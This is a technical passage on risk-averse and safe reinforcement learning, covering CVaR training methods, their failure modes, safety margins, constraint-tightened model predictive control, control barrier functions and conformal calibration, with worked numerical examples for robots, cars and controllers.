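A smaller α gives a more cautious measure of severity, but it can hide differences in how often controllers fail. At α = 0.1%, the worst 0.1% of episodes for both A and B are all failures that score −200, so the two controllers have the same conditional value at risk even though A fails four times as often.

There are two principled ways to choose α. A designer who wants the CVaR limit to guarantee a chance constraint can set α equal to δ, the permitted probability of failure. If simulator error is the greater concern, the designer can set 1/α to the largest factor by which the simulator might understate the probability of a bad episode. These methods can give different values. For example, a permitted failure rate of 0.1% gives α = 0.1%, while a simulator that understates the probability by at most a factor of 20 gives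 α = 5%.

The choice of α is also hard to postpone until after training. One family of methods trains a single controller that takes the current risk level as an input, so that it can serve many values of α. But Godbout and Durand construct a case in which no such controller is best for every starting level, and they recommend training separate controllers for the levels that matter.

The main objection to CVaR is that it averages failures much rarer than α with ordinary outcomes, which reduces their effect. Suppose a controller normally scores 100 but scores −10,000 once in 100,000 episodes. At α = 5%, this failure lowers its CVaR by only about 2 points. If the controller scored 103 in ordinary episodes and still failed at this rate, its CVaR would be higher than that of a controller that always scores 100, so training would favor it.

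With a cost that is zero in ordinary episodes, the dilution is exact. If failures are rarer than α, then

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z] / α

so a CVaR limit of d is the same as an expected-cost limit of αd. For the three controllers, limiting the CVaR of damage to 100 at α = 5% is therefore the same as the expected-damage limit of 5 that led training to select A.

Reducing α addresses the dilution but makes estimation harder. Sarykalin and colleagues describe optimization problems with several CVaR limits at different levels, so a designer could add a limit at 0.001% to one at 5%. At 0.001%, only ten of a million episodes fall in the tail.

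## Training a controller on its worst outcomes

A training batch often contains only a few dozen episodes, so the worst 5% or 10% may be one or two episodes. The basic method for raising conditional value at risk (CVaR) trains the controller on only those episodes.

### The CVaR policy gradient

The CVaR policy gradient sets y in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to an estimate of the value at risk, then differentiates the formula with respect to the network's weights. As Luo and Delage present it, one update works as follows:

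1. Run the current controller for N episodes and record the return R of each.
2. Find q̂, the return at the edge of the lowest fraction α.
3. Discard every episode with a return above q̂.
4. Give each remaining episode the weight R − q̂, and move the network's weights in the direction

(1/αN) Σ (R − q̂) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The outer sum runs over the remaining episodes. R − q̂ is never positive, so the update can only make actions less likely. An episode that scores 150 points below q̂ has a weight of −150, and one exactly at q̂ has a weight of zero.

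With N = 20 and α = 0.1, the method keeps two episodes and discards the other 18. If q̂ is the second-lowest return, the episode with that return also has zero weight, so one episode determines the whole update.

As a result, the controller learns nothing from successful episodes. Suppose a robot that nearly always fails finds a route that works in one episode out of 20. That episode has the highest return in the batch, so the method discards it. The update makes some failed actions less likely, and successful actions become more likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) named this problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*.

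The gradient can also vanish. If all the worst episodes have the same return, each of them equals q̂ and has a weight of zero. Controller A from the earlier sections scores −200 in the 2% of episodes that fail and 100 in the rest. With 20 episodes per batch and α = 0.1, there are three cases:

- In 67% of batches no episode fails. The two worst returns are both 100, and the update is zero.
- In 27% of batches exactly one episode fails. Its weight is −300, and the controller learns from it.
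- In 6% of batches two or more episodes fail. Now q̂ is −200, every weight is zero, and the controller learns nothing from the batches with the most failures.

Estimating q̂ differently, such as by interpolating between neighbouring returns, would make some of the batches in the last group usable, but none in the first.

### Sampling hard conditions more often

Greenberg and colleagues changed which episodes the program collects. They used cross-entropy sampling, which, after each batch, makes conditions like those behind the worst episodes more common in the next.

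The program then has to correct for having changed the odds. Suppose a large late-night meal occurs in 1% of an insulin pump's simulated runs and causes the worst ones. If the simulator includes the meal in 20% of runs instead, each run with the meal should get a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, and each run without it a weight of 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. A typical batch of 20 now contains four runs with the meal, which together carry 1% of the total weight, so at α = 1% the tail consists of those four runs. If the meal still occurred in only 1% of runs, just 18% of such batches would contain a run with the meal.

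If the program left out the weights, it would train the pump for patients who eat this way one night in five, and the pump would be more cautious than the designer asked for.

This method requires at least partial control over the environment's randomness, as Luo and Delage point out. A simulator can produce a late meal on request, but a real patient or a real street can't. The designer also has to make the dangerous condition something the program can vary. And if the new odds make another danger ten times rarer, each episode that contains it counts ten times, so the estimate of that danger becomes noisier. (The same reweighting helps with testing.)

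### Getting more from ordinary episodes

Other remedies leave the environment alone and try to learn something from every episode.

**Mixing in a risk-neutral policy.** *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combines an ordinary policy, trained for average return, with an adjustable one. The ordinary policy can learn from all the data. The mixture helps mainly when the cautious and ordinary controllers would act alike in most states. This is true of a car that only has to avoid one icy bridge, since lane-keeping and braking are the same on either route, but not of a car that should drive more slowly everywhere.

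**Reweighting rewards.** *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) trains a separate network to predict the probability that an episode will end in the tail, given the current state and the reward so far. The method then multiplies each step's reward by this probability and trains the controller as usual. Every episode contributes to training, but the method works well only if the predictions are accurate.

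*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that, for a fixed y, maximising the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is the same as maximising E[min(R, y)], so a return above y counts as y. Success still matters because an episode that reaches the cap scores better than one that doesn't, but exceeding the cap earns no extra credit. The cap can also apply step by step. If the cap is 60 and the running total goes from 50 to 70, the step earns 10 instead of 20.

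The right cap is the value at risk of the controller with the best CVaR, which the designer doesn't have yet. A wrong cap can select a wrong controller. At α = 5%, B has the best CVaR of the three controllers, and its value at risk is 90:

| Cap | Capped mean of A | Capped mean of B | Capped mean of C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 84.2 | 88.55 | 79.55 | B |
| 95 | 89.1 | 88.55 | 84.5 | A |
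| 100 | 94 | 88.55 | 89.5 | A |

Any cap above about 94.4 selects A, despite its much lower CVaR.

### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage use the definition of CVaR as the average of the value at risk (VaR) over all levels from 0 to α. Their objective is

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α + ω · (average of VaR_β for β between 0 and α)

where ω is between 0 and 1. Both terms are the same quantity, so the best controller doesn't change. What changes is the estimate of the gradient, because a program can learn VaR one step at a time, from all episodes.

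A critic network learns the distribution of future return from each state, as a list of quantiles. At the start of an episode, the program draws a level β between 0 and α, and the corresponding quantile becomes the target return. Suppose the target is 40 and the first step earns 5. Ignoring discounting, the rest of the episode must earn 35. The new level is the rank of 35 among the returns the critic predicts from the new state. The level falls after a lucky step, because 35 is then easier to reach, and rises after an unlucky one.

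In the simplest version of the update, an action gets a weight of β if the result reaches the target and β − 1 if it falls short. At a level of 10%, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. An action that falls short in 20% of cases then has an average weight of −0.1 and becomes less likely, while one that falls short in 5% has an average weight of +0.05 and becomes more likely. Good results therefore affect training, which addresses the blindness to success.

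There is no proof that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary initial controller and critic. Luo and Delage respond that ω can shrink to zero during training, so that training ends with the plain CVaR gradient and its convergence properties.

### Tests in a maze, a lander and a pendulum

Luo and Delage compared these remedies on three simulated tasks, with 20 episodes per update and ten training runs per method. They left out Greenberg's method because it needs control over the randomness.

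In the maze, the controller loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The shortest path crosses a red square, which a longer path avoids. Crossing the square changes the reward by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. The lander receives a similar random bonus or penalty if it touches down on the right half of the ground, and the pendulum receives one at every step it spends to the right of a line. α was 10% in the maze and 20% in the other two tasks.

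| Method | Maze | Lunar lander | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR gradient alone | Learned no reasonable controller | Learned slowly | Learned slowly, but mostly avoided the noisy side |
| Mixed policy | Not tested | Slightly better than the CVaR gradient | Faster than the CVaR gradient, slower than the rest |
| Reweighted rewards | Improved at first, then failed | Failed | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noisy side |
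| Capped returns | High return, but took the long path only in some runs | High return, but kept landing on the noisy side in some episodes | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noisy side |
| CVaR and quantile gradients | Settled quickly on the long path | Almost always landed on the quiet side | High return, and avoided the noisy side |

The plain gradient fails in the maze because it vanishes when the worst returns in a batch are identical. This happens often early in training, when many episodes wander for the full 100 steps without finding the goal or the red square, and each scores exactly −100. Return capping had the correct cap, which the designers could work out for the maze, but it still didn't find the cautious path in every run.

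The risk in all three tasks is noise added to the reward. Landing on the right is no more physically dangerous for the lander than landing on the left. The noise is also common and symmetrical. The worst 10% of crossings of the red square score about 53 points below the average crossing, and a batch of 20 episodes contains about two of these if the controller always takes the shortcut. A physical failure that happens once in 1,000 episodes would be absent from 98% of such batches. The experiments support the claim that training with quantile gradients produces cautious controllers from small batches when bad outcomes are frequent, but they don't test whether it does so when bad outcomes are rare.

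Luo and Delage tried to find better tasks. They dropped two simulated walking robots because controllers could earn high returns by wandering near the start, which made cautious behaviour hard to define. They describe designing environments with a meaningful notion of risk as a research problem of its own.

### Why the best action depends on the return so far

Ordinary reinforcement learning can plan backwards from the end of an episode because the reward already collected doesn't affect the best next action. With CVaR it does, because maximising CVaR for a fixed y means minimising the average shortfall below y. Suppose y is 50, and at the last step the controller can take 10 points for certain or gamble, with even odds, on 0 or 30. If it has already collected 40 points, the certain 10 is better because it leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 5. If it has collected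 only 20, the gamble is better because it leaves an average shortfall of 15, compared with 20 for the certain option.

| Return so far | Average shortfall after taking 10 | Average shortfall after gambling | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 45 | 0 | 2.5 | Take 10 |
| 25 | 15 | 12.5 | Gamble |

The state is the same in every row, so a controller that sees only the state can't act correctly in both the second and third rows.

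*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) makes the problem solvable by adding the return so far to the state. For a given threshold y, the method sets every reward to zero until the end of the episode, then deducts the shortfall, which is the amount by which the return falls below y. Dynamic programming can then find the controller with the smallest average shortfall. The designer repeats the calculation for different values of y and keeps the controller with the highest value of y − (average shortfall)/α, where α is the fraction of outcomes counted as the worst.

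The method is sound, but it requires a lot of computation because the running total can have too many values, as can the remaining budget under a chance constraint. A learning program also receives no signal until the episode ends, unless it spreads the final score over the steps, as return capping does.

The search over y can also stop at the wrong peak. The expression has one peak for a single controller, but it may have several when the program picks the best controller separately for each y. With the three controllers and α = 5%, there is a peak of 61 at y = 90, where B is best, and a lower one of −20 at y = 100, where A is best. A search that starts at y = 97 and only moves uphill ends at the lower peak and picks A. The search therefore has to cover the whole plausible range of y.

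### A decomposition that gave wrong answers

A risk level is more convenient to track than a running total because it always lies between 0 and 1. Chow and colleagues proposed tracking it in 2015, in the paper that described CVaR as protection against an adversary with a limited budget.

For a controller that is already fixed, the idea is correct. At each step, the adversary multiplies the probability of moving to state s′ by a factor ξ(s′), and the risk level there becomes α · ξ(s′):

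CVaR_α = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) · ξ(s′) · CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(return from s′)

The new level shows how much of the budget is left. With α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double a probability. If it doubles the probability of reaching some state, the level there is 1, no budget remains, and the outcomes from that state are averaged using their ordinary probabilities.

Chow and colleagues searched for the best controller by choosing the best action inside the minimum, separately for each state and risk level. Later methods adopted this step, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this step can give the wrong answer.

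Their counterexample has a single decision. The system starts in state 1 or state 2, each with probability 50%. In state 2 the controller receives 10. In state 1 it can choose a safe action that yields 0 or a risky one that yields −50 with probability 40% and 100 with probability 60%. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.5.

The true answers follow from the definition. With the safe action, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half consists of the 20% of cases that score −50 and another 30% that score 10:

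(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14

The safe action is best, and no controller can do better than 0.

In the decomposition, the adversary chooses z, the new probability of starting in state 1, anywhere from 0 to 1. In this example z also happens to be the risk level in state 1. Three values of z show what goes wrong:

| z | Value of the safe action | Value of the risky action | Higher of the two |
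|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

At z = 0.4, for instance, the adversary has enough budget left to make the risky action lose every time, which gives 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 10 = −14.

A controller has to commit to an action before the adversary chooses z, so each action's guaranteed value is the lowest number in its column, which is 0 for the safe action and −14 for the risky one. The decomposition reverses this order. The adversary chooses z first, and the controller then picks the better action for that z. The lowest number in the last column is 4, so the method computes a CVaR of 4, which no controller can achieve. This minimum occurs at z = 0.6, where the two actions tie, so the calculation gives no reason to avoid the risky action, whose true CVaR is −14. Dividing the risk levels more finely doesn't help, because the error comes from the order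 of the choices.

Hau and colleagues also explain that VaR doesn't have this problem because its decomposition maximises over both risk levels and actions, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter. The quantile gradients above rely on this. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that CVaR can also be learned step by step if it applies to the cost of a single operating period in a system that has reached a steady state. However, that measure doesn't distinguish a run of bad periods from isolated ones.

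### No single controller for every risk level

Godbout and Durand looked in the controllers themselves for the cause of the error. A controller that reacts to the risk level has one action for each combination of state and level. In the counterexample, it chooses the safe action in state 1 at levels below 0.6 and the risky action at levels above 0.6.

Suppose the controller plays safe in an actual run. The worst half of outcomes then consists entirely of episodes that start in state 1. To represent this, the adversary must double the probability of state 1, which puts the level there at 1. But at level 1 the controller would take the risk, for an average of 40. The calculation therefore leaves out the case that determines the true CVaR, in which every episode starts in state 1 and the controller plays safe. Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated value can be too high but never too low,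 and that it is exact for controllers that ignore the risk level.

The decomposition does not yield the best controller for every starting level at once, although it also seemed to. Godbout and Durand's counterexample to this, mentioned in the previous section, adds a third action in state 1 to the same counterexample. One action is best when the starting α is below 0.375, another between 0.375 and 0.6875, and the remaining one above that. If the designer starts at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and follows the best controller for that level, the level on arrival in state 1 is always 0.5. To be best for all three starting levels, a single controller would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same level.

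Tracking the return so far doesn't have this flaw, but it solves the problem for only one α at a time. This is less of a disadvantage than it once seemed, because the decomposition can't produce a controller for all levels of α either.

### Learning the distribution of costs

When the CVaR limit applies to a separate cost, training can use a learned distribution of costs instead of sorting whole episodes. The best-known method of this kind is Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC). Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses stored past steps many times and rewards the controller for keeping some randomness in its actions. WCSAC adds a safety critic, a network that predicts the quantiles of the cost still to come after an action.

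The critic learns the quantiles with a lopsided penalty. For the 95% quantile, each unit of underestimation counts 19 times as much as a unit of overestimation, so the estimate settles where 5% of outcomes are higher. The training target is the cost of the current step plus the critic's own prediction for the next state, so every stored step provides some training, whether or not its episode ended badly. The average of the quantiles in the highest-cost fraction α is the estimated CVaR. In the version that McCarthy and colleagues describe, the controller then maximises

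expected future reward − λ · (estimated CVaR of future cost − d)

and λ rises while the estimate is above the limit d.

Because the network estimates the tail, its errors matter more as α shrinks. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that the error in the estimated CVaR is at most e/√α, where e is the typical (root mean square) error of the quantiles. This bound is about 4.5e at α = 5% and 32e at α = 0.1%. If a certain kind of failure never occurred in training, e may be large, and nothing in the training data will reveal it.

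WCSAC also leaves out the cost so far. It applies the same α to the future cost at every state, which is not the same as limiting the CVaR of the whole episode. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, calculated what a controller can lose by ignoring past costs. In a small example with ten steps and a cost limit of 15, they searched for the best controller of each kind:

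| What the limit applies to | Best return, state only | Best return, cost so far included |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all episodes | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Average over the worst 50% | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 9.40 | 13.93 |

Memory makes no difference under an expected-cost limit, but under the strictest limit it raises the return by almost half, because the controller can take risks while its costs are low and stop when they get high.

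Yang and colleagues propose training another critic to learn the distribution of costs accumulated by the time an episode reaches each state. The controller receives the rank of its current cost in that distribution, for example that it is higher than in 80% of episodes that reached the same state. To turn the limit on the whole episode into limits for each state, they use an upper bound on the total cost instead of its exact value, so the resulting controller may still be more cautious than necessary.

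### When caution prevents learning

A controller that avoids high costs from the start may never discover a safe way to do its task. McCarthy and colleagues demonstrated this with the guarded maze from the previous section. The short path costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it, and the long path always costs 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which satisfies an expected-cost limit of 5, but its CVaR at α = 5% is 20.

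The expected-cost method took the short path in all ten training runs. WCSAC found the long path in 60% of runs, but its success rate fell to 30% when the guard appeared in only 10% of episodes. In the other runs, the controller got stuck and took neither path, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to an overestimate of the long path's cost. Such an overestimate can persist because the controller avoids the steps that would correct it.

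Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) trains several cost critics and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. When it collects training data, it shifts each action towards a high estimate of the reward and a low estimate of the cost, so it tries actions the critics disagree about. The final controller doesn't use these optimistic estimates. ORAC found the long path in all runs with the guard at 15% and in 80% of runs with the guard at 10%. It doesn't guarantee safety during training, and it deliberately favours uncertain actions when exploring, so it is better suited to a simulator than to real equipment.

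McCarthy and colleagues also measured the tails of trained controllers, which many papers don't do. On a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simulated robot moves towards goals among obstacles, they set a cost limit of 10 and tested each of ten controllers in 100 episodes:

| Training method | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost, worst 25% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
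| WCSAC, α = 25% | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| ORAC, α = 25% | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |

Both CVaR methods brought the cost of the worst quarter of episodes down to about the limit, roughly a third of its level under the expected-cost method. But the expected-cost method missed even its own limit, so part of the difference reflects poor training. On a harder task with moving obstacles, neither CVaR method met the limit for the worst quarter of episodes, where the cost was 11.4 with WCSAC and 12.7 with ORAC.

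McCarthy and colleagues used a smaller tail, the worst 5% of episodes (α = 5%) rather than the worst quarter, in a simulation of a building's heating and cooling. Power cuts occur at random, and the controller can prepare by charging a battery. The limit on the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes was 720. WCSAC lowered this average from 861 to 700, and ORAC reached 703, so both met the limit. But the mean cost over all episodes fell by the same proportion, about 19%. During power cuts, the share of time with temperatures outside the comfort band fell by only about 4% with WCSAC and 11% with ORAC, and the share of unmet energy demand rose slightly. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from ordinary operation rather than from better handling of power cuts. A CVaR limit on total cost allows this because a reduction in the cost of the worst episodes counts equally wherever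 in the episode it occurs.

### Checking the critic against real episodes

In WCSAC, the safety critic's estimate also determines λ. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low just when the controller is least safe. Keswani and colleagues therefore use the ordinary λ update, with the CVaR of recent episode costs in place of the average cost. The controller still uses the critic to choose actions, but the critic's underestimates no longer lower the penalty. This makes the signal for updating λ noisier, because a window of 100 episodes has only five in its worst 5%. Their method also adds random noise to the training of several reward critics, which keeps them from all making the same mistakes.

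They compared it with WCSAC and four expected-cost methods on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each and a cost limit of 25. It had the lowest or joint-lowest mean cost on seven tasks and stayed within the limit on all ten. On the two-legged Walker2d, its mean cost was 5.1, against 29.1 for WCSAC, and its return was about 11% higher. On a task where a simple robot had to reach goals, WCSAC had the lower cost, at 3.2 against 16.9, but only half the return.

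These are averages over episodes, so they show that the method controls mean cost well, but not how it affects the tail it was designed to limit. Keswani and colleagues also tried a much stricter limit in a driving simulator, where the average could be no more than 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode. Their method and WCSAC did best, but none of the methods they tested met the limit.

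## Safety margins

Several of the trained controllers described so far slightly violated their limits. One remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. The gap between the two limits is the *safety margin*. A designer can apply the margin to limits on the state, to the cost budget or to the permitted probability of failure.

Suppose a robot must never come within 0.3 m of a person. If the designer makes it keep at least 0.5 m away, the margin in the state is 0.2 m.

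The Hopper runs of Spoor and colleagues had an average cost just under the limit of 25, so a margin in the cost budget would help. If a stricter limit lowered the average to 14.75 and left the standard deviation at 6.23, about 95% of runs would stay below 25, assuming normally distributed costs (14.75 + 1.645 × 6.23 = 25).

The designer can put the margin in the probability by training for a limit of δ − ρ to obtain δ, where ρ is similar to the one in the certificate guarantees. For example, the SPG-REINFORCE lunar landers exceeded their 5% limit by 1.7 percentage points, so training for 3.3% might have brought them to 5%.

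Lowering the permitted probability of failure makes failures even scarcer in training, while adding a margin in distance produces more events to learn from. For example, a robot may be trained to stay 0.5 m from people when a real failure means coming within 0.3 m. If it comes within 0.5 m in 3% of episodes and within 0.3 m in 0.1%, a batch of 100 episodes contains about three breaches of the enforced limit, but only about one batch in ten contains a real failure. However, training then controls the rate of near misses, and the designer has to work out what that implies for real failures.

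### From a distance to a probability

Suppose the robot's sensor overestimates the distance to a person by a random error, and the controller keeps the measured distance at or above 0.3 m plus a margin. The true distance can fall below 0.3 m only if the error is greater than the margin. If the error follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, it exceeds 2.33 standard deviations with probability 1%. A one-sided failure rate of 1% therefore needs a margin of about 0.23 m, so the controller should keep the measured distance at or above 0.53 m.

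This is the risk at one moment, with the robot right at the enforced limit. If it stays there for 100 moments with independent errors, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. By Boole's inequality, allowing only 0.01% per moment keeps the total risk at or below 1%, but it raises the margin to 0.37 m. As *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* notes, designers can reduce the excess caution by allocating the risk unevenly. If only five of the 100 moments bring the robot near anyone, each of those can have a 0.2% risk, and a margin of 0.29 m is enough.

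If errors follow a bell curve, adding only 14 cm to the margin cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.01%. The same addition helps much less when the errors have heavy tails. The table applies the same margins to errors with the same standard deviation that follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which extreme values are much more common.

| Intended failure rate | Margin under a bell curve | Actual failure rate with heavy tails | Margin needed with heavy tails |
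|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 m | 1.4% | 0.26 m |
| 0.1% | 0.31 m | 0.64% | 0.59 m |
| 0.01% | 0.37 m | 0.38% | 1.28 m |

At 1% the two distributions nearly agree, so a test with a few hundred measurements would probably not reveal the problem. At 0.01% the real failure rate is 38 times the intended one. A designer who knows only the mean and standard deviation can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution but requires a margin of almost 1 m for a 1% failure rate and about 3.2 m for 0.1%.

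Chaudhary and colleagues avoid such formulas when training their spacecraft controller by taking quantiles from simulated flights. But the controller still receives only the mean and covariance of the spacecraft's possible states, so during flight it cannot distinguish a heavy-tailed distribution from a thin-tailed one with the same mean and covariance.

Treating correlated errors as independent can make a safety margin too small. Averaging 25 independent readings would cut the standard deviation from 0.1 m to 0.02 m, and the margin needed for a 1% failure rate to about 4.7 cm. But if fog or a badly mounted sensor gives every pair of readings a correlation of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.072 m, and the 4.7 cm margin fails about 26% of the time.

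Correlation between errors over time can also lower the number of failed episodes. If the error is constant within an episode, the original 0.23 m margin gives a failure rate of 1% per episode instead of 63%. However, in a failed episode the robot may then be too close to the person the whole time it follows them.

### Constraint tightening

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the system to plan the next several steps, carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again. If a plan passes an obstacle at exactly the minimum allowed distance, say 0.3 m, a small model error is enough to cause a failure. Robust MPC therefore plans under tightened limits. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) states the principle that the disturbed system satisfies the original limits whenever the undisturbed model satisfies the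 tightened ones.

Suppose the model can be wrong by up to 0.05 m per step, and a feedback rule halves any existing deviation at each step. The deviation is at most 0.05 m after one step and 0.075 m after two, and it never reaches 0.1 m, so a margin that grows from 0.05 m to 0.1 m along the plan is enough. These bounds form a "tube" around the planned path. Without feedback, the deviation could reach 0.5 m after ten steps. The planner also has to tighten the limits on actions to leave some steering and braking power for the corrections.

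With a learned model, the 0.05 m has to come from data, and the guarantee fails if the true error is larger. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control* points out that replanning also makes the failure probability of the path actually followed hard to assess. Each plan may satisfy a chance constraint over the steps it covers, but the next plan replaces it after one step.

Planning at every step is also slow for complicated systems, so some designers train a neural network to imitate the planner. The network's actions will differ slightly from the planner's, and tightening the constraints can allow for this error too. If actions must lie between −1 and 1 and the network may be off by up to 0.05, the planner has to stay between −0.95 and 0.95. The planner also needs a margin on the state limits, because a slightly wrong action moves the system off the planned path.

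In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) designed a planner that tolerates action errors up to a fixed size. They then tested the network on samples to confirm with high confidence that its errors stay within that size, using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) fixed the permitted error first, generated training data from the tightened planner, and alternated between training and checking until a network passed. A larger permitted error makes it easier to find a network that passes, but keeps the planner further from the real limits.

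A larger safety margin can make some collisions more frequent. *PA-SaR* (2026) compared ordinary MPC with two tube-based versions over 500 matched search-and-rescue missions in which robots could suffer unplanned displacements. Ordinary MPC had at least one collision with terrain, a victim or fire in 48% of missions. Neither tube-based controller hit terrain or a victim, but the one with a fixed tube ran into fire more often than ordinary MPC. This may be because, when a robot's own position catches fire, the controller rejects an escape route if a displacement might push the robot back into the flames, though the paper did not verify this. Ordinary MPC completed the most missions, 97.2%, but only 50.2% of its missions were completed without a collision.

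### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) checks one action at a time instead of a whole plan. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the robot, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.3 m.
2. The designer limits how fast h may fall: h(next state) ≥ (1 − φ) · h(current state), where φ is between 0 and 1.
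3. For each action the policy proposes, a model predicts the next state.
4. If the prediction meets the condition, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the closest action that does.

With φ = 0.2, a robot that starts at h = 1 m can reduce h to 0.8 m, then 0.64 m, then 0.51 m. It can approach quickly from a distance but has to slow down near the obstacle, and h never reaches zero.

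The last two steps are an *action filter*. The filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged most of the time and works with any policy, learned or not. For many systems, finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times per second. However, every state where the filter operates must have an action that meets the condition, and h is a control barrier function only if this holds.

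To protect against model error, the filter can subtract a margin c from the predicted value:

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − φ) · h(current state)

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) defines the *barrier loss* as the amount by which the real h falls short of its prediction. As long as the loss never exceeds c, the real system meets the original condition and stays in the safe set if it starts there.

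A small c can have a large effect. With φ = 0.2, an allowance of c = 0.05 m per step keeps a robot an extra 0.25 m from obstacles, because the filter makes it back away whenever h is less than c/φ.

### Wrong models and weak brakes

A barrier built on the wrong model can fail often. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) simulated a small racing car with a conventional control barrier function (CBF) filter based on a simpler model of how cars move, and between 29% and 35% of episodes were unsafe.

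The limits of motors and brakes can cause failures even when the model is correct. A car that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s and 2 m to stop from 4 m/s. If h measures only the distance to an obstacle, a fast car can have a positive h and still be unable to avoid a crash. This is the distinction drawn earlier between the safe set and the feasible set.

Vamsi and colleagues train a network to represent h and label a state as safe only if at least one simulated emergency manoeuvre avoids a collision. The simulations use a model of the car learned from data and respect the real actuator limits. At 4 m/s, a planner without the filter had unsafe episodes on 12 of 200 new track layouts. With the filter it had none and succeeded just as often, although zero in 200 is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%. When no action satisfies both the barrier condition and the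 actuator limits, the filter relaxes the barrier condition, so it always returns an action, but that action may be unsafe.

Filters also work on policies not trained for safety. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) added one to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task success fell only from 62.9% to 61.4%.

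### Training the margin into the policy

A designer can instead build the margin into the policy. *CBF-RL* (2025) filters the policy's actions during training and adds a reward for satisfying the barrier condition. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs safely without a filter. Omitting the filter saves computation at every control step, but leaves nothing to check the policy's actions in situations unlike those in training.

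*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) creates a margin through the reward alone, by subtracting a penalty when the controller comes closer to an obstacle than a chosen distance. Controllers were trained at a radius of 30 mm and tested at 55 mm. With a penalty distance of 80 mm, they collided in 5.8% of episodes. With 40 mm, or with half the penalty, they kept a clearance of about 25 mm, which the larger radius would eliminate, and collided in about 42%.

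Doubling the penalty almost eliminated collisions, but in three of the ten training runs the controller never learned to reach the goal. Only about 55% of episodes ended at the goal without a collision. A margin in the reward penalizes the controller for getting too close but doesn't prevent it from doing so, so the clearance it keeps can differ from the distance the designer chose.

### Margins from data

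Conformal prediction sets a margin without assuming a bell curve or any other distribution. For a permitted miss rate δ:

1. Collect n errors that played no part in building the model.
2. Sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Use the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin.

With 500 errors and δ = 10%, the margin is the 451st smallest error. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, it is among the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, or just over 90%. Heavy tails don't matter because only the ranks count. However, for δ = 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 errors, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest of them.

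The "equally likely" step requires *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old errors and the new one would not change their joint probability. Successive errors in one episode usually lack this property, since a robot that misjudges a distance now will probably misjudge it a moment later. Using the largest error of each episode as one data point solves this if the episodes are independent, and the resulting margin covers whole episodes. A change in conditions is harder to handle. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, prove that coverage falls by at most ε if the distribution of errors shifts by ε in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. However, ε is usually unknown in advance, and they did not estimate it.

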